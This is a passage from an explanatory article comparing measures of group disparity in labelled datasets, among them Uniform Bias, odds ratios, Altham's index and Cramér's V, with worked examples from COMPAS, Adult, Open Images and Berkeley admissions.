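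Ducher's Z divides the difference between the actual and expected counts by the largest difference the margins allow in that direction. If the margins allow a count of zero, the Z for a shortfall is Uniform Bias with its sign reversed, so −0.9 means 90% of the expected records are missing. In the Adult dataset, Z is −0.55 for high-earning women and low-earning men, and 0.55 for the other two cells. Its size matches the normalised difference that Žliobaitė recommended.

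### Rare and common image labels

The choice of measure matters more when a dataset has thousands of labels, because an auditor can examine only the ones with the largest gaps. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem using Open Images, a photograph collection with nearly 20,000 labels. The labels used, including "man" and "woman", were machine-generated, so the associations could come from the photographs or from the labelling system.

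The researchers calculated each label's association with "woman" and with "man" and took the difference. When association is measured by pointwise mutual information, the label's overall rate cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' rates. Ranking labels by this difference therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the impact ratio. The researchers compared this ranking with rankings by the mean difference and by normalised pointwise mutual information.

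| Measure | Images per label in the top 100 | Labels among the 15 most associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 6,104 to 785,045 | Beauty, Happiness, Fashion |
| Pointwise mutual information | 15 to 10,551 | Dido Flip, Treggings, Boho-chic |
| Normalised pointwise mutual information | 34 to 270,748 | Long Hair, Lipstick, Dido Flip |

The mean difference favoured common labels and pointwise mutual information favoured rare ones, because low rates limit differences but make ratios unstable. Some labels in the top 100 by pointwise mutual information appeared with "man" in only one image. The most extreme ratios came from labels with little data, even though in theory the ratio doesn't depend on how common a label is.

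The normalised version found both rare and common labels because it reduces the scores of rare combinations. A combination that occurs in 1% of images has three times the normalised value of one with the same lift that occurs in a millionth of them. Aka and colleagues recommend this version for datasets with many labels, arguing that common labels with moderate ratios still need checking. They prefer it to grouping labels by frequency, which would require a separate threshold for each group.

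The normalisation does not test statistical reliability, though. "Dido Flip", a hairstyle label on only 140 images, still ranked second among the labels most associated with women.

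## Whether odds ratios extend to many groups and labels

Statisticians have used odds ratios for tables of any size for decades, although one reason Scarone and colleagues give for preferring Uniform Bias is that "there is no version of OR for the general setting", meaning data with several sensitive attributes and any number of labels. Negri and Sprumont's *Size Invariant Measures of Association* (2014) reports that Yule and Maurice Kendall discussed measures built from a larger table's odds ratios in 1950, and that Leo Goodman showed in 1969 how to use the full set of odds ratios to study patterns of association. However, a larger table has several odds ratios, and no way of combining them into one number keeps all the advantages of the two-by-two case.

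### Odds ratios within a larger table

An ordinary odds ratio can be calculated for any two groups and any two labels from the four cells of the table they share. In the COMPAS data, non-white people have 5,175 high scores and 25,126 low ones, so their odds of a high score rather than a low one are 0.206. White people have 1,648 high scores and 16,361 low ones, so their odds are 0.101. The odds ratio is 2.04 for high against low, and the same calculation gives 1.51 for medium against low and 1.35 for high against medium.

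Any two of these three values determine the third, since 1.51 × 1.35 = 2.04. Each value also depends on only two of the labels. If the number of medium scores doubled in both groups, the odds ratio for high against low would still be 2.04, although both groups would have a lower rate of high scores.

Splitting the data by sex as well gives four groups. With six pairs of groups and three pairs of labels, there are 18 odds ratios. The lecture notes *Two-Way Contingency Tables* explain that (r − 1)(c − 1) odds ratios are enough to describe a table with r rows and c columns, and that these can be chosen in more than one way. One way is to compare every other group with a reference group and every other label with a reference label. With white men and low scores as the references, the first two columns below contain the six odds ratios needed.

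| Group compared with white men | Medium against low | High against low | High against medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1.42 |
| Non-white women | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| White women | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Dividing these odds ratios by one another gives the other 12. For example, the odds ratio between non-white men and white women for high against low is 2.22/0.86, or 2.57 when calculated from the unrounded values, which is the largest in the table. An auditor who chooses a different reference group will report different values, but they contain the same information.

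Another choice is local odds ratios, which compare neighbouring rows and columns. For COMPAS by race, these are the 1.51 for medium against low and the 1.35 for high against medium. Local odds ratios suit ordered labels, because each ratio describes one step up the scale. They are less suitable for unordered groups, such as the four here, because which groups are neighbours depends on the order in which they are listed.

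An auditor who wants one odds ratio for each group and label, in the same format as Uniform Bias, can compare the group with everyone else and the label with all other labels. The odds of a high score are 4,510 to 26,632 for non-white men and 2,313 to 27,343 for everyone else, so the odds ratio is 2.00. Pedreschi and colleagues used this measure, called odds lift, to search for discrimination; here it is applied to one of several labels. It is easy to calculate for any group, but it depends on how common each of the merged labels is. If the dataset contained only a quarter of the low scores, the odds ratio would be 1.76.

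### Rebuilding the table from its odds ratios

The (r − 1)(c − 1) odds ratios contain all the information in the table except its margins. Once the margins are fixed, the same number of cells can vary freely (six for the four COMPAS groups).

We can recover the cells with iterative proportional fitting, which starts from any table with the right odds ratios and repeatedly corrects its margins. For COMPAS by race, a suitable starting table has 1, 1 and 1 in the white row and 1, 1.51 and 2.04 in the non-white row. We multiply each row by the constant that makes its total equal the group's size, then each column by the constant that makes its total equal the label's frequency. Correcting the columns changes the row totals, so we repeat both steps. The odds ratios stay the same throughout because the constants cancel out, as they do in a two-by-two table.

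| Non-white people's scores | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1.51 | 2.04 |
| After one round | 22,458 | 8,007 | 4,824 |
| After two rounds | 25,089 | 8,722 | 5,170 |
| Actual counts | 25,126 | 8,732 | 5,175 |

After a third round, every cell differs from the actual count by at most one. *Discrete Copula Diffusion* (2024) credits Sinkhorn with proving in 1964 that a table without zeros can always be rescaled to the required totals.

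The result is also unique. Suppose two tables, A and B, have no zeros and share the same odds ratios and margins. As *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) explains, tables with the same odds ratios differ only by row and column multipliers, so log(B/A) in each cell is a row constant plus a column constant. Because B − A sums to zero along every row and every column, the product of log(B/A) and B − A sums to zero over all cells. Each cell's product is positive unless the two cells are equal, so the tables must be identical.

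Negri and Sprumont use the same multipliers to extend Edwards's theorem to tables of any size. If an auditor wants a measure that never changes when a row or column is multiplied by a positive constant, that measure must be a function of the local odds ratios.

Iterative proportional fitting can also make the odds ratios easier to read. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) uses the same kind of balanced table as the proof of Edwards's theorem and applies it to Yule's data on smallpox vaccination at three hospitals, where very different margins had hidden how similar the association was across hospitals. If we rescale COMPAS so that the two racial groups are equal in size and the three labels are equally common, non-white people have 41% of the low scores, 51% of the medium scores and 58% of the high scores. These percentages show the direction of the gap and depend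 only on the odds ratios, but they describe a hypothetical dataset.

Zeros in a table limit the method. If one cell of a two-by-two table is zero, the odds ratio is zero or infinite whatever the other three cells contain, and multiplying by a positive number cannot remove the zero. *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) shows that in a larger table with zeros, the odds ratios of the two-by-two subtables may not be enough to determine the rest. Uniform Bias does not have this problem because it equals 1 for a group without the label.

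An auditor with several sensitive attributes can treat each combination, such as non-white women, as one row, and the same theorem applies. Keeping sex, race and label as three separate variables is more complicated. In *Multi-way contingency tables with uniform margins*, Perrone, Fontana and Rapallo (2024) found that even when each of the three variables has only two values, a unique solution requires many more constraints than in a two-way table, and the analyst has to choose some of them.

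### Cumulative odds ratios for ordered labels

The labels low, medium and high have an order, which cumulative odds ratios take into account. We split the scale at one point and compare the groups' odds of being above it. For non-white against white people, the odds ratio is 1.68 for a medium or high score against a low one:

(13,907/25,126) / (5,404/16,361) = 1.68

For a high score against a low or medium one, the odds ratio is 1.87. Both ratios are above 1, so non-white people tend to have higher scores wherever we split the scale.

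Cumulative odds ratios use every record at each split. They also make it easier to compare non-white women with white men. Comparing two labels at a time can be confusing here, because the odds ratio is above 1 for high against low but below 1 for high against medium. The cumulative odds ratios are both above 1, at 1.18 and 1.09, so non-white women's scores are somewhat higher overall.

The proportional odds model, a common model for ordered labels, assumes that the cumulative odds ratio is the same at every split. It summarises the gap between two groups in one number with a direction, however many labels there are. For COMPAS by race, that number would be a compromise between the two cumulative odds ratios, 1.68 and 1.87. Whether that matters depends on how the scores are used. If judges treated only high scores differently, the second odds ratio would be the relevant one.

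The disadvantage is again that cumulative odds ratios are only partly invariant. Changing the group sizes doesn't affect them, but changing the label frequencies can. If the dataset had only a quarter as many low scores, the 1.68 would stay the same, because that split doesn't merge low scores with any others, but the 1.87 would fall to 1.64.

Reporting only one of the splits would reduce COMPAS to two labels and discard information. In *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables*, Chiu and Kang (2025) found that statistical tests that allow for unmeasured differences between groups can be better at detecting an association when they use all the categories than when they first reduce them to two. Their result is about detecting an association rather than measuring its size, but it is a reason to keep all three labels when checking whether a gap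 exists.

### Log-linear and multinomial logit models

Log-linear models describe every cell of a table at once. *Modelling conditional and marginal association in contingency tables* calls them standard tools for studying association in tables with many variables. For groups and labels, the model is

log(expected count) = constant + group term + label term + interaction term.

The group and label terms account for the margins. There is one interaction term for each cell, and if all of them are zero, the label is independent of the group. For two groups, g and h, and two labels, y and z, the logarithm of the odds ratio is

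interaction(g, y) − interaction(g, z) − interaction(h, y) + interaction(h, z).

Adding a constant to a whole row or column of interaction terms doesn't change any odds ratio, so we need a convention to fix their values. A common one makes each row and column add up to zero. For the four COMPAS groups, the terms are:

| Group | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
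| White men | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Non-white women | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| White women | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

This table is the closest equivalent to Uniform Bias. It has a positive or negative value for every group and label, needs no reference group, and depends only on the odds ratios. The largest values occur where we would expect, among non-white men and white women at the two ends of the scale.

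However, the values are harder to interpret. The 0.30 for non-white men and high scores means that the count is e^0.30, or 1.35, times what the other three terms would give on their own, but the actual surplus over independence is 29%, not 35%. The sign can also be misleading, since non-white women have a positive term for medium scores but 2% fewer of them than expected under independence. These differences arise because the term compares the cell with averages that give every group and every label equal weight, not with the overall label rate.

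A multinomial logit model has the same odds ratios but predicts the label from the group. It extends logistic regression to several labels, with one equation for each label except the reference. For COMPAS by race, the equations are

log odds of medium against low = −1.47 + 0.41 × (1 for non-white, 0 for white)

log odds of high against low = −2.30 + 0.72 × (1 for non-white, 0 for white).

The coefficients, 0.41 and 0.72, are the logarithms of 1.51 and 2.04. A researcher can add other attributes as predictors, and can include sex and race separately or as combined groups. Including them separately assumes that the odds ratio for race is the same for men and women. A researcher can test this assumption using the ratio of the two odds ratios.

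### Altham's index and the largest odds ratio

An auditor who has to rank many datasets may still want a single number. Averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios is no help, because reversing the order of two groups changes the sign, and values in opposite directions can cancel out. Altham's index, named after the statistician P. M. E. Altham, squares them instead. Counting each pair of groups and each pair of labels once,

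Altham's index = 2 × √(sum of squared log odds ratios).

For COMPAS by race, the index is 2 × √(0.41² + 0.72² + 0.30²) = 1.76. It is zero only if every odds ratio is 1, and it has no upper limit. It also tends to be higher for larger tables, because they have more odds ratios to add up.

The intrinsic association coefficient corrects for this. R Documentation's *Intrinsic Association Coefficient* describes it as the standard deviation of the interaction terms in a log-linear model. When every cell has equal weight, it equals Altham's index divided by twice the number of cells. The table below compares these measures with the largest odds ratio and Cramér's V.

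| Dataset and grouping | Odds ratios | Altham's index | Intrinsic association coefficient | Largest odds ratio | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1 | 2.55 | 0.319 | 3.58 | 0.216 |
| COMPAS, sex | 3 | 1.33 | 0.111 | 1.72 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS, race | 3 | 1.76 | 0.147 | 2.04 | 0.116 |
| COMPAS, sex and race | 18 | 3.59 | 0.150 | 2.57 | 0.096 |

Altham's index is higher for COMPAS by sex and race than for Adult, even though Adult's only odds ratio is larger than any of the 18 in COMPAS. The intrinsic association coefficient is higher for Adult. Splitting COMPAS by sex as well as race leaves this coefficient almost unchanged but lowers V.

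Bouchet-Valat (2022), in *General Marginal-free Association Indices for Contingency Tables*, connects the two indices with odds ratios and adds a version of the coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. If λ is the coefficient, this version is

√(1 + 1/(2λ)²) − 1/(2λ),

which gives 0.14 for COMPAS by race and 0.29 for Adult. Bouchet-Valat used it to study how often people in 149 European regions had partners with a similar education or social position. The paper also observes that no general index of association that is independent of the margins has gained wide acceptance. This is a weaker claim than that of Scarone and colleagues, and a more accurate one.

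Like V, Altham's index and the coefficient don't show the direction of a gap. They also give all groups equal weight, so random variation in a very small group can have a large effect. R Documentation describes an alternative that weights each cell by the group's and the label's shares of the dataset. For COMPAS by race, this gives 0.123, close to V's 0.116, but the weighting makes the result depend on the margins.

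Zeros are another problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. When a cell is zero, the software described in R Documentation adds 0.5 to every cell and advises users to check whether other values would change the result. The value added can change the odds ratio greatly. If none of the 100 people in one group have a label and 10 of the 100 in another do, adding 0.5 to each cell gives an odds ratio of 23, but adding 0.1 gives 112.

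The largest odds ratio is easier to explain because it compares only two groups on two labels. For COMPAS by sex and race, it is 2.57, between non-white men and white women for the labels high and low. Ranking datasets by the largest absolute log odds ratio gives the same order, since taking logarithms only changes the scale. But the largest odds ratio ignores every smaller gap and, like the largest gap in rates, is sensitive to sampling error.

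### A limit on measures that ignore group sizes

Negri and Sprumont prove that some of these problems have no complete solution. If a group with more of a label than expected gains some from a group with fewer than expected, and gives up the same number of another label in exchange, the margins stay the same and all four affected cells move further from independence. A measure of association should therefore rise. But with four or more groups, no continuous measure that ignores group sizes rises in every such case.

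The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Their example has four groups with favourable rates of 33%, 40%, 60% and 67%.

1. A measure that ignores group sizes doesn't change if we shrink two of the groups until they hardly affect the expected counts. The requirement then applies to the remaining two groups alone, so widening the gap between any two groups must raise the measure.
2. Suppose the 60% group gains favourable labels from the 33% group. The gap between them widens, so the measure must rise. If it gains them from the 67% group instead, that gap narrows, so the measure must fall. Now make the group that loses the labels enormous, which the measure also ignores. Its rate hardly changes, so in both cases the only real change is a small increase in the 60% group's rate. A continuous measure can therefore neither rise nor fall.
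3. By the same reasoning, a small decrease in the 40% group's rate can't change the measure. Making both changes would then leave it the same, but they widen the gap between the 40% and 60% groups, so by the first step it must rise. This is a contradiction.

Altham's index can even fall when groups' label rates move further from the overall rate. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people in one group, with a favourable rate of 10%, and 100 in each of three others, with rates of 15%, 60% and 60%. The overall rate is 11%. If the 15% group gains five favourable labels from the largest group, its rate rises to 20% and the largest group's falls slightly, so both move further from the overall rate. V rises from 0.221 to 0.222, but Altham's index falls from 9.58 to 9.10. The index falls because it gives the four groups equal weight, and the 15% group has moved closer to the two groups at 60%.

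The theorem applies not only to odds ratios but also to the largest difference between groups' rates, which also ignores group sizes. V satisfies the requirement because it takes group sizes into account.

For smaller tables, with two groups and three labels, Negri and Sprumont show that the largest odds ratio, with each pair arranged so that its value is at least 1, is continuous, doesn't depend on the margins and always rises when it should. The 2.04 for COMPAS by race is therefore a sound single measure of association for anyone who wants one with no dependence on the margins. For two groups and more than three labels, they can still rank tables by comparing the largest odds ratios, then the second largest and so on, but they don't express this ranking as a continuous measure.

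### The claim by Scarone and colleagues

The claim is wrong about what exists, since odds ratios do have a general form. That form could have been used to test Scarone and colleagues' correction to COMPAS. After they add 11,621 records, the six odds ratios comparing the other groups with white men all round to 1.00, which confirms that the label is independent of the group.

Uniform Bias also has many values, so this weakness is not specific to odds ratios. For the four groups and three labels, Uniform Bias has 12 values, while six odds ratios contain all the information about association.

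The claim is more persuasive as a point about interpretation. One formula gives the Uniform Bias of any group and label, with the same meaning each time. White women's value of 0.384 for high scores, for example, corresponds to 234 missing scores. An odds ratio can't be converted into such a count without the margins. The odds lift and the interaction terms come closest to the format of Uniform Bias, but the odds lift loses the invariance and the interaction terms lose the direct comparison with the overall label rate.

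Calculating the general forms is not a major obstacle, because packages for the statistical language R already cover several of them. One package, described on R Documentation, calculates the intrinsic association coefficient and Altham's index. Another, on R's main software archive, CRAN, can plot odds ratios for a table with two rows and any number of columns.

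## Whether group sizes and label frequencies should count

An odds ratio does not depend on the margins of its table, which are the group sizes and label frequencies, whereas Uniform Bias and Cramér's V depend on both. The two margins usually have different causes. In hiring, for example, the number of women who apply affects the group sizes, and the number of jobs affects the label frequencies. A measure can depend on one margin without depending on the other, so leaving out each one needs a separate justification.

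### Two separate invariances

A measure is invariant to group sizes if multiplying every count in a group's row by the same constant doesn't change its value. It is invariant to label frequencies if doing the same to a label's column doesn't change its value.

| Measure | Invariant to group sizes | Invariant to label frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, Yule's Q and Y | Yes | Yes |
| Impact ratio | Yes | No |
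| Mean difference | Yes | No |
| Difference in a group's share between labels | No | Yes |
| Uniform Bias | No | No |
| Cramér's V | No | No |

Multiplying a whole row or column by a constant doesn't change the odds ratio, because the constants cancel. The impact ratio and the mean difference use only the groups' rates, which change when a column is scaled but not when a row is. The fourth measure is affected only by scaling a row. In Adult, women's share of low earners exceeds their share of high earners by 24 points, a difference that depends on how many women are in the data but not on how common high incomes are. Uniform Bias divides by the overall label rate, which changes when either a row or a column is scaled. V is the geometric mean of the mean difference and the fourth measure, so it depends on both group sizes and label frequencies.

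Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, also treat immunity to group sizes and immunity to label frequencies as separate properties, but they define immunity differently. They generated all 553,270,671 ways of distributing 56 people among the eight combinations of group, actual label and predicted label, and checked whether the spread of each measure's possible values changed with group sizes or label frequencies. For the difference in favourable predictions, which is the mean difference applied to a model's output, the spread changed with both. In a group of two people, for example, a rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so large differences are more likely. A measure can therefore be invariant in the sense of the table above and still be erratic when a group is small.

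### Making Adult's labels equally common

Developers often balance the labels in a dataset before training, because a model may recognise a rare label poorly. Adult has 24,720 low earners and 7,841 high earners, so we can balance its labels by counting each high earner 24,720/7,841 = 3.15 times. The 1,179 high-earning women then count as 3,717 and the 6,662 high-earning men as 21,003. This raises the rate of high incomes from 10.9% to 27.9% for women and from 30.6% to 58.1% for men. The table also shows the effects of balancing only the sexes and of balancing both sexes and labels.

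| Measure | As recorded | Labels equal | Sexes equal | Both equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Impact ratio | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Mean difference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Difference in women's share | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Uniform Bias (women) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Cramér's V | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Each person's sex and income are the same in every column. Yet an auditor who compared the first two columns would conclude from the mean difference or V that balancing the labels had widened the gap, and from the impact ratio or Uniform Bias that it had narrowed the gap. Uniform Bias changes partly because the group sizes change too. Most high earners are men, so giving high earners more weight lowers women's share of the dataset from 33% to 27%.

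When the groups are the same size and the labels are equally common, the last four measures all equal Yule's Y, 0.31. In the data as recorded, they range from 0.20 to 0.55, entirely because the group sizes and label frequencies are unequal.

Multiplying a column represents a change in which records the dataset includes. A label can also become rarer because its definition changes, and then the odds ratio may change too. Suppose an auditor of the COMPAS data first counts both medium and high scores as the unfavourable label, then only high scores. The label's overall rate falls from 31.8% to 11.2%. Between non-white and white people, the odds ratio rises from 1.68 to 1.87 and the ratio of rates from 1.43 to 1.75, while the difference in rates falls from 10.8 percentage points to 5.7.

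### The same rates in groups of different sizes

Scarone and colleagues argue that a measure should respond to group sizes. They imagine 1,000 people, with a favourable rate of 40% in a protected group and 50% among everyone else, and vary only the size of the protected group. In every row below, the impact ratio is 0.8, the mean difference is 0.1 and the odds ratio is 1.5.

| People in protected group | Favourable labels | Expected under independence | Uniform Bias | Cramér's V |
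|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 396 | 396.99 | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
| 900 | 360 | 369 | 0.024 | 0.061 |
| 400 | 160 | 184 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 40 | 49 | 0.184 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.99 | 0.198 | 0.020 |

Scarone and colleagues repeat the exercise with rates of 20% and 80%. The impact ratio is 0.25 and the odds ratio 16 in every row, but Uniform Bias runs from 0.015 to 0.749. They think the rows show completely different degrees of disparate impact, and they call it a flaw that the impact ratio and the mean difference don't distinguish between them.

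The case against this view starts from how the overall label rate works. It is an average weighted by group size, so comparing a group that makes up 99% of the data with the average means comparing it almost entirely with itself. Its disadvantage nearly vanishes from the number unless the remaining 1% fare many times better. If r is the impact ratio and q is the share of people outside the group, then

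Uniform Bias = q(1 − r) / (q + (1 − q)r).

This approaches 0 as the group fills the dataset and 1 − r as the group becomes very small. With an impact ratio r of 0.8, the limits are 0 and 0.2, which is the range in the table.

Group sizes can therefore determine whether the same gap meets a threshold. In these examples, Scarone and colleagues treat an absolute value below 10% as acceptable. If one group has a 40% rate and the other 50%, the group with the lower rate would pass once it made up more than about 56% of the people. With rates of 20% and 80%, it would pass at about 96%. An employer could meet the limit without narrowing the gap by attracting more applicants from the group it hires less often.

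Still, the low value makes sense when the number of favourable labels is fixed. In the first row, the 990 people have 396 of the 401 favourable labels, and the other ten have five. If the labels are jobs and the employer has no more of them, equal rates would require moving only one job. If the employer can add jobs, raising the large group's rate to 50% would take another 99.

The gap also reappears if the auditor calculates Uniform Bias for the ten other people. Their value is −0.25, which means they have 25% more favourable labels than expected. The gap seems to disappear only when an audit reports the larger group's value alone. An auditor cannot reveal the gap this way with V, because V has one value for the whole table and is low whenever either group is tiny.

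Scarone and colleagues take another set of examples from Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw (2016), in which the label frequency varies instead. In both cases below, the group is 10% of the people.

| Group's rate | Everyone else's rate | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 41% | 51% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.18 |

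They count a Uniform Bias of 18% as evidence of bias in both cases. But the formula above contains only the impact ratio and the group's share, so the two values had to be equal, and their agreement is not evidence that the gaps are equally serious. The federal contractor office's 2020 rules, by contrast, treated a difference of less than three percentage points as not practically significant, because critics had questioned the impact ratio at low selection rates. Under that rule, only the first gap would be too small to matter.

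### The portability debate in epidemiology

Medical researchers have long argued about a version of the label-frequency question. A trial shows how much a treatment changes the risk of an outcome, and doctors apply the result to patients whose baseline risk, the risk without treatment, may differ from that in the trial. They would like a measure that stays the same when the baseline risk changes.

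Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argued that the odds ratio is that measure. Their paper, which opened a series headed *Controversy and Debate*, called for replacing the relative risk, or ratio of rates. They argued that the relative risk depends more on how common the outcome is than on the treatment, and pointed out that it can't be large for a common outcome. If half of untreated patients have the outcome, no treatment can more than double the risk. They proposed using the odds ratio to calculate the risk under treatment for any baseline risk. Doi and colleagues repeated the case in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), where "portable" means that the value doesn't depend on baseline risk.

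The ceiling on ratios applies to labels too. Men in Adult are 2.79 times as likely as women to have a high income, which would be impossible in a population where more than 36% of women had a high income. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one avoids the problem, because 0.36 times any rate for men is a possible rate for women. The ceiling is therefore a stronger reason to choose the direction of a ratio carefully than to give up ratios.

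Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, quote both sides, including the critics Xiao and colleagues (2022), who thought it possible that no measure is portable and suggested reporting effects for different baseline risks. They also urged researchers to avoid odds ratios where a ratio or difference of risks is available, partly because people misread them. With a baseline risk of 20%, an odds ratio of 2 means a risk of 33.3%, not the 40% that a risk ratio of 2 would give. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, observed that a constant relative risk and a constant odds ratio are both purely empirical assumptions, with no theory behind either.

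That last objection most damages the claim of portability. The proof of invariance applies when researchers sample one outcome more heavily than another. It can't show that a treatment has the same odds ratio in sicker patients, which is a claim about biology. Colnet and colleagues discuss Anders Huitfeldt's counterexample, in which two cities force people to play Russian roulette. Anyone who would otherwise survive the study period has a one in six chance of dying from the game. The odds ratios below follow from the risks in the paper.

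| | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without the game | 1% | 5% |
| Risk of death with the game | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| Ratio of death rates | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| Difference in death rates | 0.165 | 0.158 |
| Odds ratio | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Ratio of survival rates | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The game is equally dangerous in both cities, yet the odds ratio is four times as high in Los Angeles. Only the ratio of survival rates is the same in both, because the game can kill only people who would have survived without it. A beneficial treatment can help only people who would have had the outcome without it, so the relative risk is constant instead. In the paper's data on blood pressure treatment, the relative risk of stroke is 0.6 both for patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and for those with a baseline risk of 20%, while the odds ratios are 0.60 and 0.55. In 1958, Sheps had proposed the underlying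 rule, which was to divide by the number of people whom the factor could have affected.

Sheps's rule also applies to labels. It explains why the impact ratio for hiring suited the earlier example of a manager who rejects half of the women a company would have hired. If a manager instead hires a fixed share of the men the company would have rejected, the ratio of rejection rates stays constant. The odds ratio varies in both cases.

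Colnet and colleagues favour the difference in risks. They consider only measures whose overall value is a weighted average of the values in subgroups, which excludes the odds ratio. They prove that, of these measures, only the difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline risk both within subgroups and overall. Researchers may then need to know fewer characteristics of a new population to predict the effect there. But the theorem covers only cases in which the effect, measured as a difference, doesn't depend on the baseline risk, and they acknowledge that Russian roulette isn't one of them.

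### The debate over occupational segregation

Researchers who study occupational segregation between men and women have argued about whether group sizes and label frequencies should count, with occupations as the labels. The usual measure is the index of dissimilarity, D, which is the total variation distance between women's and men's distributions across occupations. D doesn't depend on how many women are in the workforce, but it does depend on the sizes of the occupations.

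The sociologists Maria Charles and David Grusky objected to this dependence in several works, including the book *Occupational Ghettos* (2004). They wanted to compare countries with different economies, and D can differ between two countries just because one has more office jobs. They proposed log-linear models and an index, A, built from odds ratios. To calculate A, we take the logarithm of the ratio of women to men in each occupation, find the standard deviation of these values across occupations, and raise e to that power.

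Suppose an economy has 90 women and 10 men in nursing, 10 women and 90 men in engineering, and 100 of each in office work. D is 0.40 and A is 6.0. If office work then grows to 400 women and 400 men, every occupation keeps the same mix of women and men, but D falls to 0.16 while A stays at 6.0.

Critics such as the economist Martin Watts, who debated Charles and Grusky in the journal *Demography* in 1998, preferred indices that take occupation sizes into account. The example also supports their view, because the share of people working in an evenly mixed occupation has risen from 50% to 80%, and someone who cares about workers' daily experience would want a measure to reflect that.

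Giving every occupation equal weight also makes A sensitive to how finely statisticians divide the workforce. If they split office work in the original economy into ten job titles, each with ten women and ten men, A drops from 6.0 to 2.5, while D stays at 0.40. If an occupation has no women, its logarithm is undefined.

Charles and Grusky's index is better for judging whether men and women enter the same kinds of work, given the jobs that exist, while D is better for estimating how many people would have to change jobs to even out the distribution.

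### Choosing an invariance for a purpose

A measure should not depend on group sizes or label frequencies that result from how the data was collected. For example, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on label frequencies to compare a dataset before and after label balancing, or to compare two lenders that keep different fractions of their repaid loans in their data. If the datasets also include different fractions of each group, the measure must not depend on group sizes either, and only the odds ratio and its transformations meet both requirements.

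When a dataset includes all of an employer's applicants, it shows the employer's actual hiring rate, which affects how many people a gap harms. The number of women who applied shouldn't affect how large we consider the gap in their chances. The measure should therefore depend on the hiring rate but not on group sizes. The impact ratio and the mean difference both have this property.

When a researcher gathers photographs by searching for each facial expression separately, the number of happy faces depends on the search, but the mix of people among them may be what the researcher wants to examine. The difference between a group's share of the photographs with one label and its share of those with another suits this purpose, as long as the researcher is also interested in the group's overall share of the photographs.

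Some purposes require a measure that depends on both group sizes and label frequencies. Someone dividing a fixed number of places among groups needs to know how many places would have to move, and Uniform Bias expresses that number as a share of a group's expected places. V is suited to measuring how much a record's group reveals about its label across the whole dataset, so by design a tiny group contributes little to it.

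It is less obvious whether label frequencies should count when searching thousands of labels for the largest gaps. Aka and colleagues set out to detect gender bias equally well for "car" and for the much rarer "Nissan Maxima", which suggests a measure that ignores label frequencies. To see how frequency affected the rankings, they added an artificial label to Open Images and varied its count, keeping fixed the ratio of its appearances with "man" to those with "woman". Its rank changed roughly as expected from each measure's formula. Despite their original aim, they recommended normalised pointwise mutual information, which depends on label frequency, because the ratios for rare labels were based on so few images.

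Comparing firms or years with truly different hiring rates is harder, because no invariance guarantees that a measure will have the same value when applicants are treated the same way. An auditor can choose a measure by arguing for a particular mechanism, as in the roulette example. Otherwise, it is safest to publish each group's hiring rate, so that readers can calculate the odds ratio, the impact ratio and the mean difference.

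## Holding other attributes fixed

If an employer's hiring rate varies by job and men and women apply for different jobs, their overall hiring rates can differ even when the employer hires both at the same rate within each job. An auditor who accepts the choice of job as a legitimate reason for a gap will compare only people who applied for the same job. The job is then an admissible attribute, people who share its value form a stratum, and a conditional measure compares the groups within each stratum. However, different lists of admissible attributes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

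### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34.6% of the women. In a 1975 article in *Science*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell found that the gap disappeared, and slightly reversed, once they compared applicants to the same department. Statistics courses usually teach the case with the six largest departments:

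| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Odds ratio (men to women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | 0.35 |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% | 0.80 |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | 1.13 |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | 0.92 |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | 1.22 |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | 0.83 |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | 1.84 |

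Overall, men's odds of admission were 1.84 times women's, but women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments. Only department A's odds ratio is further from 1 than chance would easily explain, and women had the higher odds there.

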